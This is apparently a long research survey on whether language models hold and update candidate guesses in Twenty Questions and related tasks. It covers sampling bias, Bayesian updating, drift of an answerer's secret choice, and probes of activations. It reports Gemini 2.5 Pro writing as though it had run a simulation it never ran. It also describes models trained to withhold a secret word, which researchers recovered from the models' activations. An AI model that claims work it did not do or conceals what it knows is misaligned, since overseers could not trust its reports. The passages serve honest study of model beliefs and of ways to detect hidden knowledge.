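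Neither kind of unaided summary consistently beat the greedy answer. A few of the smaller models gained a point or two, but most of the larger ones did worse, especially after step-by-step reasoning. Summaries of 20 sampled answers beat the greedy answer for 15 of the 16 models, and summaries of 10 did so for 14. The models could evidently write a good summary when given sampled answers, but without samples they had trouble working out what their answers would be.

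The greedy answer is a hard baseline to beat, because each model gave the same answer every time on 7% to 71% of the questions, and the ideal summary for those questions is that one answer. Still, four models trained to reason at length also wrote summaries that scored worse than their greedy answers. Kirchhof and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries, but it improved only on the questions it had trained on.

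Kirchhof and colleagues also looked at errors in the step-by-step summaries of Qwen2.5 72B. On 36% of the questions, the summary offered several answers although the sampled ones all agreed. On 7%, it offered one answer although the samples differed. They describe whether the summary offers several answers as nearly independent of whether the samples differ. Their figures suggest a weak connection, since the summary offered several answers on 67% of the questions where the samples agreed and 85% of those where they differed.

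These summaries had no minimum length. A top-five probe requires five answers, so it overstates the number of alternatives whenever the model would give the same answer every time. The problem may be less serious in the middle of a guessing game, where several items usually fit, than on factual questions with one right answer. A researcher can also estimate the answer distribution without a list by asking for one guess in each of 20 side branches and counting the results.

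Podolak and Verma (2025) are more optimistic about reasoning in *Read Your Own Mind*. They found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence, and that forcing it to reason at length before answering made the stated confidence much more useful. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn from its own reasoning that a question is hard, and lower its confidence, without being able to name the answers it would give on other attempts.

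### When sampling keeps returning one favourite

A defender of the top-guess probe could object that *SelfReflect* uses the wrong standard. If a model gives the same answer almost every time, repeated sampling will make it look certain even when it has other serious candidates. Some of the summaries in the 36% may therefore have named real alternatives that the samples missed.

There is good evidence that sampling can hide alternatives in this way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they asked it to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A every time. Raising the temperature would hardly help, because for some of their tasks the gap between the top two options was so wide that a 70/30 split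 would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2. But when they asked GPT-4o to write out the distribution in a single reply, the distribution it wrote was almost exactly right.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues compared three model families, and in each one the version with this training sampled less accurately than the version without it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to the human ratings used in training, because people tend to prefer familiar text. That can't be the whole explanation, since Jang and colleagues found the same loss in a Mistral model whose developers publicly describe its training as using no such ratings. If a model says "ukulele" 93 times out of 100 partly because training concentrated its probability on fewer answers, we can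 learn little from the rarity of "guitar" about how well a guitar fits the dialogue.

But this evidence supports lists less than it might seem to. In the 70/30 task, the prompt gave the right distribution, so GPT-4o only had to repeat it. Jang and colleagues also used survey questions without giving such figures in the prompt. GPT-4o's description of how people would answer those questions was much closer to the real results than the combined answers of simulated respondents were, but this shows knowledge of public opinion. In a guessing game, nobody gives the model the right probabilities, and the list is meant to show what the model itself considers likely.

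Lists have favourites of their own, too. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports results for six models on a creativity test that asks for a list of unrelated words. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families. A list may therefore replace one habitual answer with five. (Sampling possible answers for Twenty Questions can run into the same trouble, as when the samples in a system named BED-LLM clustered on a few names.)

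However, the alternatives that models add without sampling do occasionally include the correct answer. An automatic judge in the *SelfReflect* experiments found the correct answer in 71.3% of greedy answers, 74.1% of step-by-step summaries and 76.0% of summaries based on sampled answers. The defender's objection is therefore plausible for some of the unsupported names, but these results don't show which ones.

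One way to look for independent support for a particular name is to forbid the model's favourite answer. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. If the instruction had only removed 42 and left the other numbers in the same proportions, 37 should have made up about 11% of the original answers. In the guitar game, a researcher could ask for a single guess other than the ukulele, repeat this in many side branches and see whether the guitar or the violin comes up more often. This comparison would not depend on either name's place in a list, though the word "ukulele" in the instruction might still make related instruments more likely.

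A researcher with access to token probabilities can compare the other candidates at the point where the model begins its first guess. Even if the favourite has a probability of 0.999, the researcher can still measure the order of the rest. The model's training habits may have changed that order. When Arabi and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin that should come up heads 0.5% of the time, it gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. But the comparison would at least reveal an error like the one in the invented example, where the drum is three times as likely as the ukulele before the model writes "guitar", but the list ranks the ukulele above the drum.

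## Whether the guesses fit the answers already given

At turn 10 of the guitar game, GPT-4 was told that the hidden item wasn't for board games. Its next list still included dice, in fifth place. The guess is defensible because people also gamble with dice, but most players would have ruled it out. GPT-4 may have lost track of the reply, or it may have kept track but written a list that didn't reflect it. We can't tell which from a single list, but later experiments tested how well models' guesses fit the replies over many games.

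### What a reply should do to the guesses

At a minimum, every guess should fit every reply so far. A researcher can check this one guess at a time, without knowing what probability the model assigned to each item at the start.

A stricter standard also covers how much weight each guess should have. Under Bayes' rule, the guesser multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the reply if that candidate were the hidden item, then rescales the results to sum to one:

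Pₜ(θ) = Pₜ₋₁(θ) × P(yₜ | θ, xₜ) / Σ Pₜ₋₁(θ′) × P(yₜ | θ′, xₜ)

Here θ is a candidate, xₜ is the question at turn t, yₜ is the reply, and the sum is over all candidates θ′. P(yₜ | θ, xₜ) is the likelihood, and Pₜ is the posterior.

If every reply were clear-cut, each likelihood would be 0 or 1 and the rule would only delete candidates, but some replies are ambiguous. At turn 3 of the guitar game, the answerer said that the item fits in one hand. One can hold a guitar by its neck, but a guesser who took the reply strictly would have deleted the guitar twelve turns before GPT-4 named it.

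The table applies the rule to four candidates with invented starting probabilities. It assumes that an answerer thinking of a guitar would say "yes" to the question about one hand half the time, and that all other replies are certain.

| Candidate | At the start | After "Fits in one hand?" Yes | After "For board games?" No |
|---|---|---|---|
| dice | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0 |
| deck of cards | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
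| harmonica | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| guitar | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The first reply halves the guitar's probability relative to the others. The second removes the dice and redistributes their probability among the other three items in proportion to what each already has. If the answerer then says the item is related to music, the harmonica's probability rises to 0.8 and the guitar's to 0.2. A guesser who had set the guitar's probability to zero after the first reply could not raise it again, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero.

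The deck of cards stays one and a half times as likely as the harmonica through both replies, because the two items fit each reply equally well. A ranked list can therefore be tested by checking whether two candidates keep their order after a reply that fits both equally well. A new name on the list isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may have ranked sixth before.

### Making a model check its own guesses

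*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes a guesser for Twenty Questions that keeps an explicit set of candidates and uses it to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. The candidates need to fit the replies already given, but even GPT-4o, when asked for candidates, regularly proposed some that contradicted earlier replies, and the problem grew as the game went on.

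Guesses could also contradict the answers very early in a game. In one game, the first two answers had established only that the hidden person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice. GPT-4o-mini's fifteen candidates included Martin Luther King Jr., Nelson Mandela and Frederick Douglass, but also Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Both women fit the second answer very well, which apparently outweighed the first.

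BED-LLM deals with such misfits by having the same model check every candidate:

1. The model reads the questions and replies, newest first, and lists varied candidates that fit all of them. The system aims for at least fifteen.
2. For each candidate and each earlier question, the model judges how likely the recorded reply would be if that candidate were the hidden item. It sees only the candidate and the one question, not the rest of the dialogue.
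3. The system discards a candidate if any recorded reply gets a probability below 0.2.
4. If too few candidates remain, the system asks for more, up to a limit of three rounds.
5. All the survivors get equal probability. At the next turn, they have to pass only the newest question.

In the invented example, this procedure would discard the dice but keep the guitar, since 0.5 is well above the threshold. It would then give the deck of cards, the harmonica and the guitar a weight of one third each. BED-LLM therefore removes guesses that don't fit the answers, with some tolerance for doubtful replies, but isn't meant to reproduce the weights the model itself would give the guesses.

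Choudhury and colleagues had a good reason to ignore those weights. After two questions about a famous person, they drew 200 independent guesses from a model, and the guesses were concentrated on a few names such as Vincent van Gogh, even though the prompt had asked for a random choice and told the model to avoid the most obvious celebrities. Unlike listing Rosa Parks as a man, naming Van Gogh may be consistent with both replies. The fault is that the model rarely named the many other people who also fit them.

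To measure the filter's effect, Choudhury and colleagues ran the system again with the model's raw candidates. They also tried plain prompting, in which the model writes its next question and the system keeps no candidate set. The table shows the percentage of games won with 100 hidden animals.

| Model | Filtered candidates | Raw candidates | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88 | 18 | 44 |
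| GPT-4o | 93 | 25 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 25 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 33 | 40 |
| Mistral Large | 95 | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95 | 46 | 45 |

For all six models, the filtered version also won more often than the raw one when the hidden items were celebrities or everyday things. Each figure has a standard error of at most five percentage points, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

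The figures measure how often the system won, not how many guesses fit, so GPT-4o's 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of its candidates were wrong. The raw version can waste questions on telling apart animals that the replies have already excluded, and it may pick one of those animals as its best guess. It also normally names an animal in the game only when a single candidate is left, which will seldom happen if excluded animals keep coming back. These effects may be why both GPT models did worse with a raw candidate set than with none.

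### Producing a guess and checking one

The filter uses only the model's own knowledge. GPT-4o-mini included Rosa Parks in its list and then rejected her when filtering, so it evidently had the knowledge to leave her out. A guess that doesn't fit the earlier answers is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant fact about that item.

Checking a name against one reply is easier for a model than listing names that fit all the replies. Without a reasoning step, a model writing a list commits to each name before it can examine it. In a check, the model is given the name and has to consider only one property. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that satisfying all the replies at once is especially hard in guessing games because a good guesser asks about very different properties, so the model has to reconcile dissimilar information.

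Another of their comparisons supports the idea that isolation helps. When the model was also given the earlier dialogue while judging the answer to a question for a given candidate, the system's win rate was lower in 13 of 15 comparisons, though usually by less than ten percentage points. The answerer in the 2023 study had the same weakness.

The check can also reject the right answer if the answerer has made a mistake. This is less likely when one model plays both the answerer and the guesser, because its mistakes tend to match. For example, a model that wrongly believes a platypus doesn't lay eggs will give the wrong reply as the answerer, then judge as the guesser that the reply fits a platypus, so the right animal is kept. Choudhury and colleagues also paired different models, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. In the guitar game, the answerer was GPT-3.5 and the guesser was the stronger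 GPT-4, so a GPT-4 check might well have rejected the guitar at turn 3.

These results are consistent with both explanations of why GPT-4 listed dice. Its activations may have encoded the reply about board games, but GPT-4 made poor use of it when writing the list. Or GPT-4 may not have worked out that the reply counted against dice, and would have done so only if asked. BED-LLM can't distinguish these explanations because each check is a new request and starts a new computation.

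An inconsistent list can still be a truthful report, since a decision maker can hold inconsistent beliefs and report them accurately. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's stated probabilities obey the rules of probability from whether they match what the model acts on. If GPT-4 was still treating dice as a possible answer at turn 11, its list would have been accurate, even though the model had kept poor track of the earlier answers.

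A researcher could add the same check to the top-guess probe. With five guesses and ten replies, this takes fifty short requests per turn, and the share of guesses that fail would directly measure compatibility. Choudhury and colleagues say that their filter often removed a large proportion of the candidates, especially late in the game. A person would need to review the failed guesses, since some would be debatable, like the dice.

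### One reply at a time or all together

The models in *BED-LLM* are now old, and none of them reasoned at length by default. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran a similar game with newer models in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They used 40 hidden animals, allowed up to 20 questions per game, and tested five models with public weights: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6. The last three can reason before they answer, so Filbry and colleagues tested them with and without reasoning.

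The test compares two ways of getting probabilities from the same model. In the first, the model reads the whole dialogue and judges whether a named animal fits all the questions and replies. Rescaling these judgments across all the candidates gives the model's distribution. In the second, the model judges how likely each single reply would be for that animal, and a program combines the results using Bayes' rule to give a reference distribution. A model that wrongly treats penguins as able to fly can still pass if it makes the same mistake in both methods, so the test measures self-consistency, not knowledge of animals.

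The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P_ref(θ) × ln(P_ref(θ) / P_model(θ))

The score is zero when the two distributions match, and much higher when a model drops a candidate that the reference keeps. In the invented example, the reference after two replies is 0.55 for the deck of cards, 0.36 for the harmonica and 0.09 for the guitar. A model that gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 scores about 0.06. A model that gives 0.6, 0.4 and practically nothing scores about 0.95, even though its first two figures are closer to the reference. Filbry and colleagues replace zeros with one in a million because a zero would make the score infinite. They chose this measure because a guesser can still correct a weight that is too high, but not a zero.

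Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from their own reference after a few questions. Filbry and colleagues also ran a player that updated by Bayes' rule from the model's one-at-a-time judgments and chose its questions accordingly. In the end, this player gave the right animal over 30 percentage points more probability, on average, than the model did when it judged the whole dialogue. The weaker models finished with an accuracy close to zero. These results fit the pattern in *BED-LLM*, where models did well on single replies but poorly on whole dialogues.

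Reasoning closed much of the gap for all three models that could use it. The best, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, Filbry and colleagues read the probabilities of non-reasoning models from their tokens but had reasoning models write theirs out, so some of the improvement in the game could come from the change of method.

A second test makes it unlikely that the method explains everything. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins and their properties, gave the models all the relevant probabilities, and had them write the posterior with and without reasoning. In one example, the correct values were 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for the other. Gemma 4 31B wrote 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the correct values with reasoning.

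The order was right even in the poor answer. Filbry and colleagues describe this as typical of the stronger models without reasoning, while the weaker ones did no better than chance. This favors a probe that asks only for a ranking, because the order of the guesses may be right even when their percentages are wrong. But the proteins test gave the models a short, fixed set of candidates and all the numbers, whereas a guesser in Twenty Questions has neither.

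In a harder version, the posterior had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, but it wrote as though it had run a simulation and gave 85% to a protein whose true probability was about 26%. With access to Python, it ran the simulation and came very close to the right answer. A model's description of how it updated can therefore be false even when it describes the right method.

The main limit here is that Filbry and colleagues never scored a freely written list. Their candidates came from lists that the models wrote, but a filter removed misfits before the experiment tested how the models rated each named animal. Near-consistency over ten questions is therefore evidence about how well the models check named animals, and it doesn't show that five names written on request at turn 10 would all fit the replies.

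Their rerun of BED-LLM comes closer to that question. They compared it with a single prompt that told a reasoning model to think of up to ten animals that fit the answers so far, propose some questions, estimate how informative each would be, and ask the best one. This prompt matched or beat BED-LLM with all three reasoning models. The external filter apparently adds little once a model can check a name before acting on it. But the prompt spelled out the whole procedure, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models keep a set of candidates when someone just asks them to play.

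### Probabilities from separate chats

Side branches keep a model from seeing its earlier guesses, and Filbry and colleagues found that this kind of separation can make its probabilities inconsistent. Their test used forecasting questions instead of the guessing game. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% probability that someone who is not a Democrat would win. Anyone who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.05 for a certain return of 1, an arrangement philosophers call a Dutch book.

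The test covered 30 scenarios and three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, a narrower event should never be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and rewording a question should not change the answer. When related questions were asked in separate chats, the three models broke the rules more than half of the time in almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of the 30.

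These rates probably overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, and drew only one answer per question at a temperature of 0.7, so even a model whose tendency to answer around 50% never changed would often fail by chance. Side branches of one game may also agree better than separate forecasting chats, because they share the entire dialogue.

Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a probe reads out a stored belief. If a model had one settled probability for "guitar" at turn 14, it should give about the same figure in every branch, and the figures for competing instruments should not add up to more than one. Filbry and colleagues take the contradictions as a sign that the models have no persistent representation shared across separate conversations, since they can apply the rules when they see their earlier answers.

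When a model gives all its estimates in one branch of the dialogue, their agreement is weak evidence of what it represented beforehand. A model that has just written 55% for one outcome can get 45% for the opposite by subtracting the first number, which is already in its context, from 100%. The same caution applies to five guesses with tidy percentages in a single list.

### Moving too little and moving too far

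A guesser can shift its guesses in the right direction after a reply, but by too much or too little. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with tasks in which evidence arrives turn by turn. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all older than Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

The simplest task is a biased coin. The model sees up to 100 flips and has to predict the next one after each, and the probability it assigns to the answer "heads" serves as its estimate of the bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for the right estimate after n flips with h heads:

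P(heads) = (1 + h) / (2 + n)

After 30 heads in 40 flips, the estimated probability of heads under a uniform prior is 31/42, or about 0.74. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, and larger models separated coins with different biases more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1.

The overshooting may be due partly to the prompt, not just to the model's beliefs about the coin. The prompt told the model to "Predict the next flip" and to answer only A or B. If a coin lands heads three times out of four, the best single prediction is heads every time, so a model trying to give the best prediction will put nearly all its probability on heads. GPT-4o did much the same when Jang and colleagues asked it to choose A 70% of the time. Samanta and colleagues warn that their probes give an elicited distribution,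 which can change with the format, rather than a direct measurement of an internal belief.

Other results also suggest that the direction of the error depends on the task and the model. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama 3.1 70B estimate an opponent's hand in two-player poker. Across 1,084 estimates, the model's answers were closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's actions implied together, so this large model gave too little weight to the opponent's actions. The difference was small (0.014 on their measure).

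*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that models broadly follow Bayes' rule on coin flips and that most of their errors come from poor starting probabilities. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* likewise found that larger models were more consistent, but it tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions. *BayesBench* tested models that had. This training may have caused some of the overshooting, since Samanta and colleagues note that earlier research has linked it to overconfidence.

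The format of the evidence can also affect a model's estimates. Samanta and colleagues gave models the same flips either one per turn, with the model replying "Noted." in between, or all together in one prompt. The smaller models sometimes produced visibly different estimates in the two formats. The difference shrank in larger models, but their estimates remained poorly calibrated in both formats. Condensing a guessing game into a list of facts before asking for guesses, as Kobalczyk and colleagues did, may therefore produce different guesses than keeping the original dialogue.

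Taking an active part in the conversation can also lower the probability a model gives to the correct answer. In a medical task, the models judged how urgently a patient needed care. Five of the seven gave the correct level 5 to 17 percentage points less probability after advising a simulated patient than after passively receiving the same symptoms. Only the two largest showed no clear loss. A guesser also takes an active part, since its own questions make up half of the text it has to interpret.

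Samanta and colleagues also tested whether models can use something hidden once they have identified it. The models saw up to 50 film ratings by an unknown user, with the titles removed, and had to identify which of four types the user was and predict their rating of another film. The table compares two Llama models with the Bayesian answer, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the greatest possible distance.

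| Model | User's type | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger model was better at identifying the type but worse at predicting the rating. Some gap between the models' predictions and the Bayesian ones was unavoidable, because the models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. Both models had this limitation, so it doesn't explain why the larger one was worse at predicting ratings.

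### When following the rule makes the guesses worse

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation did. They conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world poorly, so combining them correctly with Bayes' rule doesn't help.

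The invented example shows how this can happen. The likelihood of "yes" to the question about one hand was 0.5 for a guitar. If a model puts it at 0.1, the exact rule multiplies the guitar's probability by 0.1 instead of 0.5 before normalizing. Suppose the guesser also asks whether the item is easy to carry, and the answerer says yes for much the same reason. The usual calculation treats the two replies as independent once the item is fixed, so the same misjudgment lowers the guitar's probability twice. If the item is a guitar, a model that reacts less strongly to the second reply breaks the rule but keeps the right answer among its likely candidates.

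This seems to conflict with the results of Filbry and colleagues, whose Bayesian player did far better than the models without reasoning. The results probably differ because the individual judgments differ in quality. A language model can easily judge whether a giraffe has four legs, and carefully multiplying such judgments works well. Chen and colleagues had fields such as medicine, science and law in mind, where a model's estimate of how likely some evidence would be is much less dependable.

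A researcher should compare a list of guesses with the hidden item as well as with the replies. At turn 15, GPT-4 moved the guitar ahead of the ukulele. The swap wasn't justified by the Bayesian standard, but it put the right answer first.

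## Whether the model holds a guess before it is asked

Two people playing the guitar game separately could both be asked for five guesses at turn 14 and write ukulele, violin, guitar, mandolin and harp. The first might have kept a running tally since the game began, crossing out some candidates and adding others after every reply, so that she only has to read off the top five. The second might not think about particular instruments until he is asked, and then reread the questions and replies to work out what fits.

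We can't tell from the lists which player is which. Asking for guesses at every turn wouldn't help, because the second player could repeat his work each time, and his guesses would narrow in the same orderly way as hers. Checking the guesses against the replies wouldn't help either, because he may well check his more carefully than she checks hers.

With people, we could identify the second player because he would take longer to answer and would be lost without the written record of the game. Neither test works on a language model. Without a reasoning step, a model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. It also works from the transcript at every turn, so removing the transcript would leave it with nothing, whether or not it already held a guess.

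### What a tally would be in a language model

A model keeps no private memory between turns, so any tally of candidates would have to be a pattern in the activations it computes from the dialogue. By the end of the answerer's latest reply, those activations might already encode "ukulele" and "violin" as candidates. Or they might encode only that the item is a non-electronic stringed instrument, and the model produces the names only when it processes the request for a list.

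A researcher can test which of these two possibilities is true by examining the model's activations before the request. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the request can't change the activations at positions before it. Anything the researcher finds at the end of the answerer's reply was therefore there without the request. The written list comes from a computation that includes the request, so it can't show that the model held those guesses beforehand, however carefully the researcher isolates the side branch.

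A guesser can play well without a running list of the remaining possibilities, because the transcript contains all the evidence. Potash's guessers had no such list, and most of them still did well.

In one intermediate case, a model might hold one favourite and make up the other four names when someone asks for five. Only the first name on the list would then reflect a guess the model already held.

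### A secret that the transcript doesn't contain

The answerer's position is different if it has to choose the hidden item itself. The choice appears nowhere in the transcript, yet every later reply is supposed to depend on it. The model therefore needs to retain the choice across the dialogue without writing it down, if it can.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a model told to "think of an object" need not have chosen one. On their account, the model makes up each reply as it goes, keeping it consistent with the earlier ones. All the objects that still fit exist "in superposition", meaning that any of them could turn out to be the secret. As a test, they propose that the player give up, ask the model to reveal the object, and then regenerate that reply. Someone who had picked an object would name the same one both times, but the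 model will sometimes name a different one that fits the earlier replies equally well.

The test is good evidence against a firm choice, but it doesn't rule out a favourite. A model that strongly favoured the guitar could still sometimes reply "banjo" because its replies are sampled randomly. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the possible objects are represented inside the model. They mention that an easy remedy is to let the model record its choice in a monologue that the player can't see. A model that reasons before it replies could do this today if its earlier reasoning stays in the context.

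Consistent replies don't show that the model made a choice. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), the model had to choose a secret noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. It lost only if a reply contradicted an earlier one. Gemini 2.0 Pro won 95.5% of its games, and Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the same family, won 82.5%. A model that chose a noun at the start would do well on this test, but so would one that only avoided contradicting its earlier replies.

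In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99, or ten named things, each with an index from 0 to 9, and told it to select one in secret. A second model asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers opened a side branch containing the whole dialogue so far and asked the first model directly for the index of the selected item. The opening instructions included notice of this request. A single digit is one token, which avoids adding up probabilities over several wordings of the same answer.

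Their main measure is the drift rate, the share of turns at which the reported choice changes:

drift rate = number of changes / number of turns

They set the answerer's temperature to 0, except for some reasoning models that didn't support this setting. So random sampling can't explain the changes for most of the models, though it might in the test that Shanahan and colleagues proposed. The table gives the average drift rates.

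| Answerer | Numbers | Named things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

A model with a fixed secret would score zero. None of these scored close to zero, and in every condition with a reported figure, the choice changed at some point in at least 94% of the dialogues.

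The differences between the rates are harder to interpret, because the drift rate depends on how quickly the replies eliminate candidates. Suppose the replies cut the number of candidates that fit from ten to five, then two, then one. A model that picked at random from the remaining candidates each time would change its choice 2.2 times on average (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5). That would be a drift rate of 31% in a game of seven turns, but only 11% in a game of twenty. Luo and colleagues don't report how long the games were or how many candidates still fit at each turn. Even the lowest rates in the table could therefore come from a model that never committed to a candidate.

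A change of choice can also reflect either a large or a small shift in the model's probabilities. For some models, the researchers used the token probabilities of the ten digits to measure how far the whole distribution moved from one turn to the next. When the candidates were named things, DeepSeek's reported choice changed more often than GPT-4o's, but its distribution moved much less (a divergence of 0.09 against 0.75). DeepSeek was apparently switching between candidates with almost equal probabilities. The same problem can arise when researchers compare top guesses from turn to turn, because a new top guess may reflect only a tiny shift in the probabilities.

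Reasoning raised the drift rate in some conditions and lowered it in others, which is surprising if a model can note its choice in its reasoning. Luo and colleagues suggest that models overthink the simple number game. Another possible explanation is that the earlier reasoning was removed from the context before the next turn, but they don't say whether it was. They do report that models keep their choice when it is stated in the context.

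They also tried to remove the drift by training Qwen2.5 14B on 1,009 dialogues from the number game, with a penalty whenever its probabilities for the ten digits moved away from those at the first probe. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%. Training on the probe replies without the penalty lowered it only to 32%. Even with the penalty, the choice changed at least once in 95% of dialogues. A lower drift rate also doesn't prove that the model is holding a secret digit. The penalty applies to the reply and not to whatever produces it, so a model that always favoured the same position in the list would avoid it too.

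All these answerers kept giving definite but inconsistent replies when asked what they had selected. The question presupposes a choice, so the model supplies one. The 2023 probe also forces an answer, since a sentence that begins "I think you are thinking of" has to end with a name. A guesser that reads nearly the same transcript each time can be expected to give similar lists, so its lists may look steadier than an answerer's secret. GPT-4, for example, kept four guesses in the same order from turn 4 to turn 5.

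### A word the model never writes

For models with public weights, a researcher can look at the activations instead of asking. A useful first case is one where the right answer is known. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of the small model Gemma 2 9B to play the describer in Taboo, each giving hints about one secret word without writing it. The word appeared nowhere in the training dialogues or the prompt, so each copy had to infer it from the hints it learned to imitate.

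The researchers had trained the models to withhold the secret word, and simply asking for it never worked. This result is little evidence of how an ordinary guesser would reply.

The researchers then searched the activations with the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities the way the model normally converts its final layer's. They gave each model ten prompts, averaged the probabilities over each reply, and ignored any word the model had written. They also tried a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The table shows how often each method found the secret word in at least one of the ten replies.

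| Method | First candidate only | Any of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | – |
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 55% |

The right-hand column lists the top five words read from the model's activations while it gives a hint, without asking it for a list. These words often include the right one. So a language model's activations can contain a specific word that a researcher can read out, even if the model's text never mentions it.

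A guesser's candidates are less likely to show up as clearly. Cywiński and colleagues put the secret word into the model's weights through repeated training, and it stayed the same in every game. A model guessing "guitar" has to form that guess within a single dialogue, when other instruments are also candidates. The researchers also chose which layer to read because the secret word often appeared there, which they could see only because they knew the word. Results were also weaker for a single reply, where the logit lens's top five contained the word 35% of the time.

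The secret word was easier to recover from the text alone than from the activations. A different model that read only the hints named the word at least once in ten tries for 95% of the trained models. Cywiński and colleagues don't expect this to work when a model is hiding something more complicated than a word. In a guessing game, though, if an outside reader can work out "ukulele" from the transcript, then finding the word in the guesser's activations has to be weighed against how easily anyone could have inferred it.

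### Forecasts before and after reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model states with the prediction of a probe on its activations. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons about a question such as who will win an election, and gives an answer with a probability. The probe is a classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activations to predict whether the answer would turn out to be right.

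The classifier was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. Answers that the model gave with about 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time. The gap in calibration error was wider for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash (0.054 against 0.287) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.102 against 0.255).

These results don't show that the activations contain a more honest forecast than the text, because the classifier was trained on thousands of forecasts labelled right or wrong, while the stated probabilities had no such correction. Someone who noticed that forecasts stated at 93% are right about 70% of the time could fix much of the problem without looking inside the model. For Eternis-Forecaster, the classifier and the stated probabilities were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and each scored a right answer above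 a wrong one about 76% of the time. In a mathematics experiment in the same study, once the researchers had recalibrated the stated confidence, it was slightly better calibrated than the classifier.

The evidence for extra information in the activations is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air than for GLM-4.7-Flash. For GLM-4.5-Air, the classifier gave the right answer the higher score 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probabilities, and it kept its advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning revealed an answer or a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was no longer clear after a similar check.

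Sarfati and colleagues also looked at when a forecast forms. A classifier that read Eternis-Forecaster's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, separated right from wrong answers about as well as one that read them later. The early activations therefore contain information about how likely the model is to succeed, but that information need not include an answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't, so a classifier could do well just by detecting whether the answer was mentioned.

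The researchers inserted an empty reasoning section into a larger version of the model's response, so that it had to answer without reasoning first. On the main test set, this forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the questions. Reasoning hardly changed the model's confidence and improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The researchers conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

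That description is fair for their purpose, which includes avoiding unnecessary reasoning. But it doesn't settle whether the model held the answer in advance, because forcing an answer is a way of asking for one. The second player could also give the same reply whether he had ten seconds or ten minutes. In forecasting, the prompt also contains the question from the start, whereas a guesser at turn 14 has not been asked for a list and only has to ask its next question.

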